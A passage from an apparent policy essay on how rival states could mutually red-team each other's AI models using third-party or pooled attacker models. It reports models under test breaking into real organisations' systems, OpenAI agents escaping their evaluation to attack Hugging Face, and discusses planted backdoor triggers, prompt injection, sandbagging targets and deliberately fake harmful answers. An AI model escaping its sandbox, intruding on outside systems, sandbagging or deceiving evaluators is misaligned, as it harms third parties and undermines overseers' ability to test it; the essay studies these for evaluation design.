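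There are also commercial testers, such as Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests AI models for hacking ability. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and says it earns millions a year. The funding round is more than five times the reported yearly budget of the American institute. But Irregular's known clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so China would have little reason to consider it neutral.

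China helped create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and it is based in Shanghai, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month (EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). No major Western democracy joined, according to *China Plants The Flag* in the newsletter aicentral. WAICO isn't known to have tested any models, and Washington would probably not accept an attacker from it.

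The closest Western counterpart is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO but would need a lot of outside help to build an attacker for frontier models.

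### The network's joint tests

The network has run three joint testing exercises. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

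The third exercise, in 2025, was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests on AI agents. Neither China nor the United States is named as a participant, although the United States belongs to the network.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with hidden instructions. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators checked them.

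The better model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. A model could also fail because it couldn't complete a harmless task, so a failure didn't always mean that the model was dangerous. Canada's team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at carrying them out.

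The judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but for Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter. In a test between the United States and China, if the same judge graded an American model in English and a Chinese model in Chinese, it could make the Chinese model look worse even if the two models behaved equally well.

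Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which two openly released models tried to solve hacking puzzles. Faults in the test computers seemed to affect 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four attempts out of ten to fail.

The exercises gave the institutes practice working together, but they didn't produce an attacker model. Most of the tasks came from public collections, and nobody revised a task after seeing a model resist it. In some cases the agent copied the hidden instruction as ordinary text, and an adaptive attacker would then have tried another wording. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. Building an attacker model would be a much bigger project than any of these.

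### What an attacker inherits from its base model

A third party without a frontier model of its own would have to start from someone else's. Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of notable AI models released in 2025, in which 59 came from American developers and one from a British developer. Using open-weight models from the French company Mistral would avoid dependence on either rival, but they may not be strong enough. The strongest open-weight base might well be Chinese, since CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking tasks than any earlier open-weight model.

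An attacker can learn to do a great deal that its base model couldn't, as the one in *Climbing the Hill* did. But reinforcement learning can only reward approaches that the attacker tries. If the base model tries an approach in one probe out of 10,000, the approach will appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight probes, so training might never pick it up. No known study has trained attackers the same way from an American and a Chinese base model and compared what they miss.

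The base model's developer could also have planted a hidden trigger that makes any attacker built on it underperform against the developer's own models. Further training wouldn't necessarily remove the trigger, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for one kind.

This would be risky for the developer, because it would have to plant the trigger before it knew whether any tester would use the model, and researchers anywhere could study the weights afterwards. A government that expected mutual testing might still consider it worth the risk. American officials already worry about such tampering. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the institute's new name, lists checking adversaries' systems for backdoors among its duties. American officials would therefore probably object to an attacker built on Kimi K3, and Chinese officials could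 object to an American base for the same reason.

Even a base model that hasn't been tampered with gives its home country an advantage, because engineers there may know the model better than the third party does and could build better practice attackers from it.

### How far behind would the attacker be?

A third party that relies on open-weight models starts behind, because the best closed models are usually more capable. It then needs time to train the attacker, and both states need time to examine the attacker. Meanwhile, the states keep improving the models it will test.

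The curve from Panfilov and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much less often attacks would succeed if the third party's base model fell behind the rivals' models. Suppose the base scores 70% on the exam, the same as the rivals' best models. If those models reach 80% by the time of the test, a general-purpose attacker's success rate would fall from about 31% to 15%. If the base started out behind, the rate would be even lower.

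Special training could make up for some or all of this, but it requires good targets to practice on and a lot of computing power. Few public institutes could afford training on the scale of GPT-Red's.

One of the rivals could lend the third party a stronger closed model to build on. If the lender ran the model on its own servers, it would see every probe during training. If it handed over the weights, it would be trusting a foreign institute with one of its most valuable secrets. Either way, the other rival would suspect that the attacker was biased towards the lender.

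### Who controls the third party?

An institute can lose its independence even if its attacker model stays the same, because the government that funds it can change its purpose. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). NIST now lists among CAISI's duties helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for superintelligence. A bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) would require a centre for AI security by law, but the Commerce Secretary would still set it up.

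The American institute couldn't be neutral in a test of American models anyway. But a British or Singaporean minister could redirect their own country's institute in much the same way, perhaps under pressure from Washington or Beijing.

The network offers limited protection against this. It changed its name and focus in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026, CAISI said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network's discussions. China is not a member and cannot respond there, just as the United States cannot respond in WAICO, where China is a member.

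Access to models can bias a tester even if its funding is secure. Suppose an institute gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements but has no such access to Chinese ones. If it published a harsh report on an American model, it could lose the access that most of its work depends on. It would risk much less by criticizing a Chinese model. This difference could affect what the institute published even if nobody threatened it.

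Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that someone develop ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they may benefit from more auditing, but the recommendations make sense. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay auditors in the United States.

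Both rival states could pay equal shares several years in advance, guarantee the tester the same access to their models, and agree that neither may dismiss the tester's director alone. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons shows that rivals can share an inspection body, but nobody has yet set up an equivalent for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. Zeng led the report from Beijing and Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge, which suggests that Chinese and Western researchers can at least agree on the aim. The report also found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification, so few of them could staff a shared testing body soon.

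### When an outside tester makes a mistake

A neutral tester can still be careless. In 2026, models from four American companies entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular.

| Developer | When the public learned of it | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations' systems, mostly by basic means such as weak passwords |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website with the same name as a fictional target |
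| Meta | 5 August | An outside company's online service, through a security flaw |
| Google | September | Three companies, using a guessed password and login details found online |

The models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a closed network, but the network had an open connection to the internet. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Google said its model stopped in all three cases, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

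Irregular later confirmed that the four companies' breaches were part of one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore describes them mainly as a failure to manage a supplier rather than as four developers losing control of their models. That is a fair reading of the cause, but it counts against a shared tester, because a single mistake by a third party testing both American and Chinese models could affect both tests.

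Irregular also didn't tell the developers until late July, though most of the breaches date from the spring. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed anything, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google notified the companies whose systems its model had entered but waited until September to tell the public, because it believed the model had done no damage. If an American model entered a Chinese bank's systems during a test, Beijing would hardly accept two months of silence, or an argument between the tester and the developer about who had left the connection open.

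Outside testers aren't necessarily more careless than developers. During OpenAI's own evaluation, its agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had left a connection open. But using an outsider creates another chance for two teams to misunderstand each other. Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, so a rehearsal of a few hundred runs could easily have missed the problem. Trying to open an outside website from the test computers would probably have revealed it. The two states should require both the tester and the host to make this check before every test and to report any breach within hours.

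### What if both rivals can inspect the attacker and veto it?

A third party need not be neutral in every respect if both rivals can inspect its attacker and refuse it. For example, China might accept an attacker that a British team built on an American model if Chinese experts found nothing wrong with it.

Examiners often fail to spot deliberate weakening, as the British auditing games showed. But a third party has less reason than a tested state to weaken the attacker it supplies, so the examination of that attacker needn't be as good. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has weakened the attacker, and that an intact attacker finds 90% of flaws while a weakened one finds 5%. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the test, a clean result would lower it to 12%, even if the examiners never detected weakening. That is only slightly more than the 9% for an attacker that is certainly intact.

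The inspection reduces the secrecy that made a third party attractive. To limit this, the third party could let both states' experts run the attacker only in the third party's own building, against reference models with known flaws, and keep the weights and transcripts there. The experts would still remember the general methods, so each state should record its model's fingerprint before the experts arrive, as in joint training. The third party would also have to retrain the attacker before the next test.

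The third party could also withhold part of the attacker's methods from the experts. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details such as working jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). That would protect the most valuable attacks, but experts who couldn't see them would find it harder to notice if the attacker failed to use them.

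A state could abuse the veto by running the attacker on its own model during the inspection, rejecting the attacker if it finds a flaw, and waiting for a replacement. The table assumes a 50% chance, before any testing, that the model has a particular flaw. It also assumes that each new attacker has a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, independently of the others, and that an attacker that misses it in private will also miss it in the test.

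| Vetoes allowed | Chance that a state with the flaw gets a clean result | Flaw still there after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% |
| 9 | 65% | 39% |

Each veto would make the rival more suspicious, but it would be better to forbid both states from running the attacker on their own models before the test. This would barely limit the inspection, because the tested state doesn't need its real model to check whether the attacker leaks secrets or breaks into networks, and the verifying state doesn't have its rival's model. The third party could enforce the rule by keeping the attacker in its own building and choosing the reference models itself.

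It would also have to guard that building well. Either state would have reason to steal an attacker that had learned secret methods from both, and so would any other government that wanted to attack American or Chinese AI systems.

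## Can several attackers be combined so that neither state has to trust the other's?

A test can use several attackers from different suppliers, each with its own allowance of queries and its own copy of the target. If any failure that both states can repeat counts, no matter whose attacker found it, then the test misses a flaw only when every attacker misses it. An additional attacker may find new flaws or none, but it can't undo what the others found. A verifying state can therefore let its rival add an attacker, even one it doesn't trust at all.

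For example, suppose the verifying state's attacker finds a certain flaw 60% of the time, if the flaw is there. The tested state adds an attacker that would find it 80% of the time if honest and 5% of the time if weakened. If the attackers miss independently, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their chances of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance of a flaw before the test.

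| Attackers in the test | Chance of finding the flaw | Flaw still there after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The verifying state's alone | 60% | 29% |
| With an honest one from the tested state | 92% | 7% |
| With a weakened one from the tested state | 62% | 28% |

The attackers need separate query allowances because, with a shared allowance, a weakened attacker could waste queries that the other needed. If the states tossed a coin and ran only one of the two, a weakened attacker would reduce the chance of finding the flaw to about a third.

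The verifying state can still misread a clean result. If it wrongly assumed that its rival's attacker was honest, it would put the chance of a remaining flaw at 7% instead of 28%. It would be safer to count only the attackers it trusts and estimate 29%, because that figure doesn't depend on whether the rival weakened its attacker. A third government that trusts neither state, but believes at least one sent an honest attacker, could rely on the lower of the two honest detection rates, 60%.

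### Do different attackers find different flaws?

Combining attackers helps even when they differ only slightly. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the prompt-rewriting loop of Chao, Robey and colleagues on 100 harmful requests, giving the same attacker model three different sets of instructions. Against a Mistral model, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. If they had failed independently, the combined figure would have been about 93%, so they had only a slight tendency to fail on the same requests. Some of the gain may come from making three times as many attempts.

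Running the same attacker more than once can also help. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each language model searched software for security flaws twice. On average, a single run found only 68% to 91% of the flaws that the model found in the two runs combined. Changing the score that guides the search has a similar effect. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared a search guided by a judge with one guided by the answers that the target was likely to write, and the two searches found partly different failures.

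In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection with a much more varied pool of attackers: one trained by reinforcement learning, one AI agent that rewrote whole attacks, and seven human experts. They then replayed every attack the pool had found against all the models covered. Without the defence, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 97.6% of the banking tasks. A fixed set of seven attacks had succeeded in only 1.5% of a broader set of tasks. The attackers' ability to adapt probably explains much of this difference, but pooling ensured that the model got no credit for resisting one attacker if another succeeded.

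Pooling the attackers' results is better than merging their methods into one attacker. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested three improvements to an automated attacker. The plain version reported 2 findings. It reported 13 with one improvement alone and 18 with another, but none with all three together. The numbers are small, and only one of these findings was a real attack, so the result is only a warning that merging methods may backfire.

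### Blind spots that all the attackers share

Suppose a test uses three attackers and each misses a flaw 40% of the time. If they miss independently, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same flaws, all three miss it 40% of the time, so the two extra attackers add nothing.

Most real groups of attackers would fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that no attacker can find a certain share of the flaws, and that the attackers miss the rest independently of one another. Each attacker still misses 40% of all flaws.

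| Flaws that none of the attackers can find | Chance that all three miss a flaw | Flaw still there after a clean result, if 50% likely before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 13% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 29% |

Attackers can have the same blind spots because they share a base model, a practice target or a judge. They may also have learned from the same published attacks and much of the same internet text. If Chinese developers trained models on the answers of American models, as the American agencies allege, attackers from the two countries may be more alike than their separate origins suggest.

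*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The supplier's name is therefore a poor guide to whether two attackers are really different.

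*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These studies measured wrong answers, not missed attacks, and no known study has measured how often American and Chinese attackers miss the same flaws. The experiment by Maple and colleagues suggests that attackers may overlap less than exam results imply. Two states could measure this overlap by running all their attackers on reference models with known flaws and counting the flaws that every attacker missed. They could also include attackers with different base models, practice targets and languages, and some human testers.

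### A mutual test, step by step

Suppose states A and B want to test each other's models with pooled attackers. Each has trained several attackers, preferably with different teams. They could proceed as follows:

1. The states agree in writing on the goals, the number of queries per attacker, what counts as a failure and how often a failure must recur. This prevents either from redefining failure after it has seen how its own model answered.
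2. Each state publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its target and of each of its attackers before it sees any of the other's models. After that, neither can train its target against the attackers it is about to face, and neither can swap in a safer target or a weaker attacker.
3. Each state delivers sealed copies of its attackers, and a random draw decides which of them run. A state that has weakened some of its attackers can't arrange for those to be the ones in the test.
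4. Every attacker runs on its own isolated computers against a freshly loaded copy of the target. Isolation limits what an attacker can steal or break into. The fresh copy prevents one attacker from spoiling the target for the next.
5. Engineers from both states check the target's fingerprint and run every recorded failure again while both sides watch. This exposes invented failures and failures that were only a fluke.
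6. After the states have agreed on the record, they destroy the disks that held the attackers and the targets' answers. This makes it harder for either to keep the other's attacker or to train an imitation of its target.

The fingerprint in the second step needs two properties, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published fingerprint reveals nothing about the model. Binding means that nobody can later present a different model that matches it. To keep the model hidden, each state should mix a secret random number into the calculation and reveal that number later. Otherwise B could compute the fingerprints of all the well-known open-weight models and check whether A's attacker was one of them.

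*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a developer should commit to a model before seeing the auditor's test data. Luck and colleagues played a dishonest developer who saw the test data first. By choosing the training data carefully, they produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on new data of the same kind. All the cryptographic checks would still succeed, because the audited model was the one the developer had committed to. They conclude that an auditor needs fresh data that is independent of the model. Two states would therefore need new goals and new or retrained attackers for each round.

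If the states commit to the attackers' weights, they cannot train the attackers further on the actual target unless they also commit to the training procedure. In that case, they could run each attacker's original and retrained versions separately.

Neither state should control which attacker is drawn. If there are ten attackers to choose from, A and B can each pick a secret number from 0 to 9 and publish the number's fingerprint. They then reveal both numbers, and the last digit of the sum determines the attacker. The result is random if at least one state picked its number at random. A state that refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's should forfeit the round. In *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking AI training, the inspectors likewise choose what to check only after the developer has posted its commitments.

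### How often must a failure recur?

In the fifth step, the states could rerun each recorded failure ten times and count it if it recurs at least twice. A real failure that occurs in 30% of runs would meet this standard 85% of the time. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers at random would produce at least two false alarms in ten runs 0.4% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. In one of its comparisons, the attack method that seemed most successful was the least successful after correction for the judge's false alarms. But collecting more answers only removes the judge's random mistakes. A judge that flags refusals because they mention bombs will flag them every time, so people should also read the answers.

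The states might disagree about what the target answered. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to settle such a dispute, in which each party commits to its own record of the calculation and a referee checks the records against the committed model. But the method assumes that both parties know the model's weights, and a verifying state would not know them. The states could instead rerun the probe in front of both delegations, which is cruder but keeps the weights secret.

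A fingerprint also can't show that a state uses the same model it submitted for testing. B could submit a careful model and give its ministries a different one.

### Who supplies the judge?

For many goals, an ordinary program can serve as the judge. If an attacker tries to make an AI agent transfer money in a simulated bank, the program only has to check whether the money moved. Both states can read such a program line by line, so it hardly matters who wrote it.

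Judging a written answer, such as advice on making a poison, is harder, and neither state would accept the other's model as the only judge. A model can favour related models when it judges them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' exams, it gave too much credit to weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it had made the same mistakes. In a safety test, shared mistakes could also make a related model look more dangerous than it is, since the judge might take a useless recipe for a working one.

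Each state could supply a judge, and both judges would read every answer. A panel of experts from the two states would then read the answers that either judge had flagged. The panel's workload would be manageable. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, so a panel would have read only 122, even with eight judges instead of two.

Some disagreements have a technical solution, such as which scores count as failures when a judge gives scores from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only the highest score. Two states can agree on the cutoff in advance and test it on sample answers in both languages.

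The two states will find it harder to agree on what counts as harm. An answer may do what the attacker asked without being able to hurt anyone, like bomb instructions that wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues counted unworkable instructions for weapons and hacking as failures, but counted fake news as a failure only if it could plausibly cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

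Mutual testing makes agreement somewhat easier because the same definition of failure applies to both models. If A argued for a lenient definition to protect its own model, that definition would protect B's as well. This only works if the states choose the definition before the test, when neither knows which model it will favour. If the panel still can't agree on an answer, the states should list it as disputed, with both opinions, so that neither can call the result clean while serious disputes remain. They should leave disputed answers out of the count of agreed failures.

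### Answers that only look harmful

Some models respond to a dangerous request with an answer that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a model that explained how to make two poisons that don't exist. The researchers told more than 80 models to write such fakes, and the better models fooled all the usual automated judges. When the models could choose between refusing and faking, some often faked, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did.

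In a test between rivals, such an answer could lead to a false accusation. It would also let a state whose model had produced real instructions claim that they were fake. Weapons experts could check the instructions, but pointing out the mistakes might reveal secrets. The researchers could detect the fakes reliably by measuring the model's internal activity. The tested state could do the same to clear its model, but it would have to persuade its rival that it hadn't rigged the measurement.

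### Could the target help to attack itself?

After an attack fails, the attacker has to work out why and write a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested whether the target should do either job. They call the model that explains the failure the critic and the model that writes the next attack the proposer. The targets were AI agents based on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in simulated companies, and the attacks were either direct requests or prompt injections. In each comparison, the same model filled every role, but an outside critic or proposer ran in a separate session and saw only what the software passed to it.

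| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside critic | Outside proposer | 57.3% |
| Target | Outside proposer | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target was the better critic because it still had the full record of what it had seen and done. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from this record, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

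The target was a poor proposer partly because it refused. The share of tasks with refusals rose from 13.9% with an outside proposer to 47.8% when the target wrote the attacks itself. But in one version of the GPT-5.1 agent, the target refused in only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate with direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. It seems to have written weaker attacks than its own diagnosis called for. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging but don't claim to know the cause.

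Having the target explain and an outsider attack also worked best in a smaller experiment with GPT-5.5. The results by task type are less reliable, because the detailed figures for workflow tasks begin with the same numbers as those for telecoms, apparently a copying error.

Nobody had trained these targets to mislead the attacker, but a tested state could train its model to do so. The model might then give an irrelevant reason for each failed attack and misdirect the attacker's remaining queries. The tested state might also withhold the target's reasoning to prevent copying.

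The verifying state can protect itself here too by pooling the failures found in two runs of its attacker, one with the target's explanations and one without, each with a full allowance of queries. Misleading explanations could then waste only the run that used them. If the attacker did much worse in that run, the verifying state would have reason to suspect the explanations. If the tested state refused to provide any, the loss would probably be modest, since the outside critic in the experiment did only 5.9 points worse.

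### Cost, access and false accusations

Pooling attackers is expensive if each has a separate allowance. If the draw selects two attackers from each state and each attacks both targets, the states must pay for eight sets of attacks, or sixteen if they run everything twice. Human testers add to the cost. The seven experts Zhang and colleagues hired worked for 144 hours and cost about $20,000. That is little for a government, but finding enough secure computers for all the attackers might be harder.

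Each additional attacker also adds less than the one before. If every attacker misses the same 20% of flaws, and each misses 40% in total, a second attacker lowers the share of flaws missed from 40% to 25%. A third lowers it only to 21%, and no number of attackers can bring it below 20%. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found little benefit from combining models that repair software. Of the 56 security flaws tested, there were only two that exactly one of the 14 models could fix. The states should therefore spend money on a few attackers that differ as much as possible.

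Pooling also doesn't help a state that can't get its own attacker into the test. If B refuses to admit A's attackers, A is left with attackers it doesn't trust, and a clean result means little to it. A could run its attacker at home and send only text, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but then the answers from B's system would leave B's territory.

The two states could instead build a data centre that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to six years. Better chip security could take a lot of research. But a simpler data centre, with strict limits on what leaves the building and staff who have little outside contact, might be possible sooner if both governments wanted it.

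More attackers also mean more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, four attackers that send 1,000 probes each will produce about four false failures against a perfectly safe model. An untrusted attacker therefore harms the evidence unless the states rerun and read every failure. They should do this before either state announces a failure.

B might also suspect that A had planted the flaw that A's attacker found, for instance by slipping poisoned documents into public text that B's developers use for training. That would be a serious charge against A, but the flaw would still be real, and anyone who learned what triggers it could use it.

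Finally, if B's attacker finds much less than A's, A might accuse B of weakening it on purpose. The British auditing games showed that experts can easily mistake genuine weakness for sabotage. When the attackers are pooled, A has little need to make this accusation, because it never relied on B's attacker.
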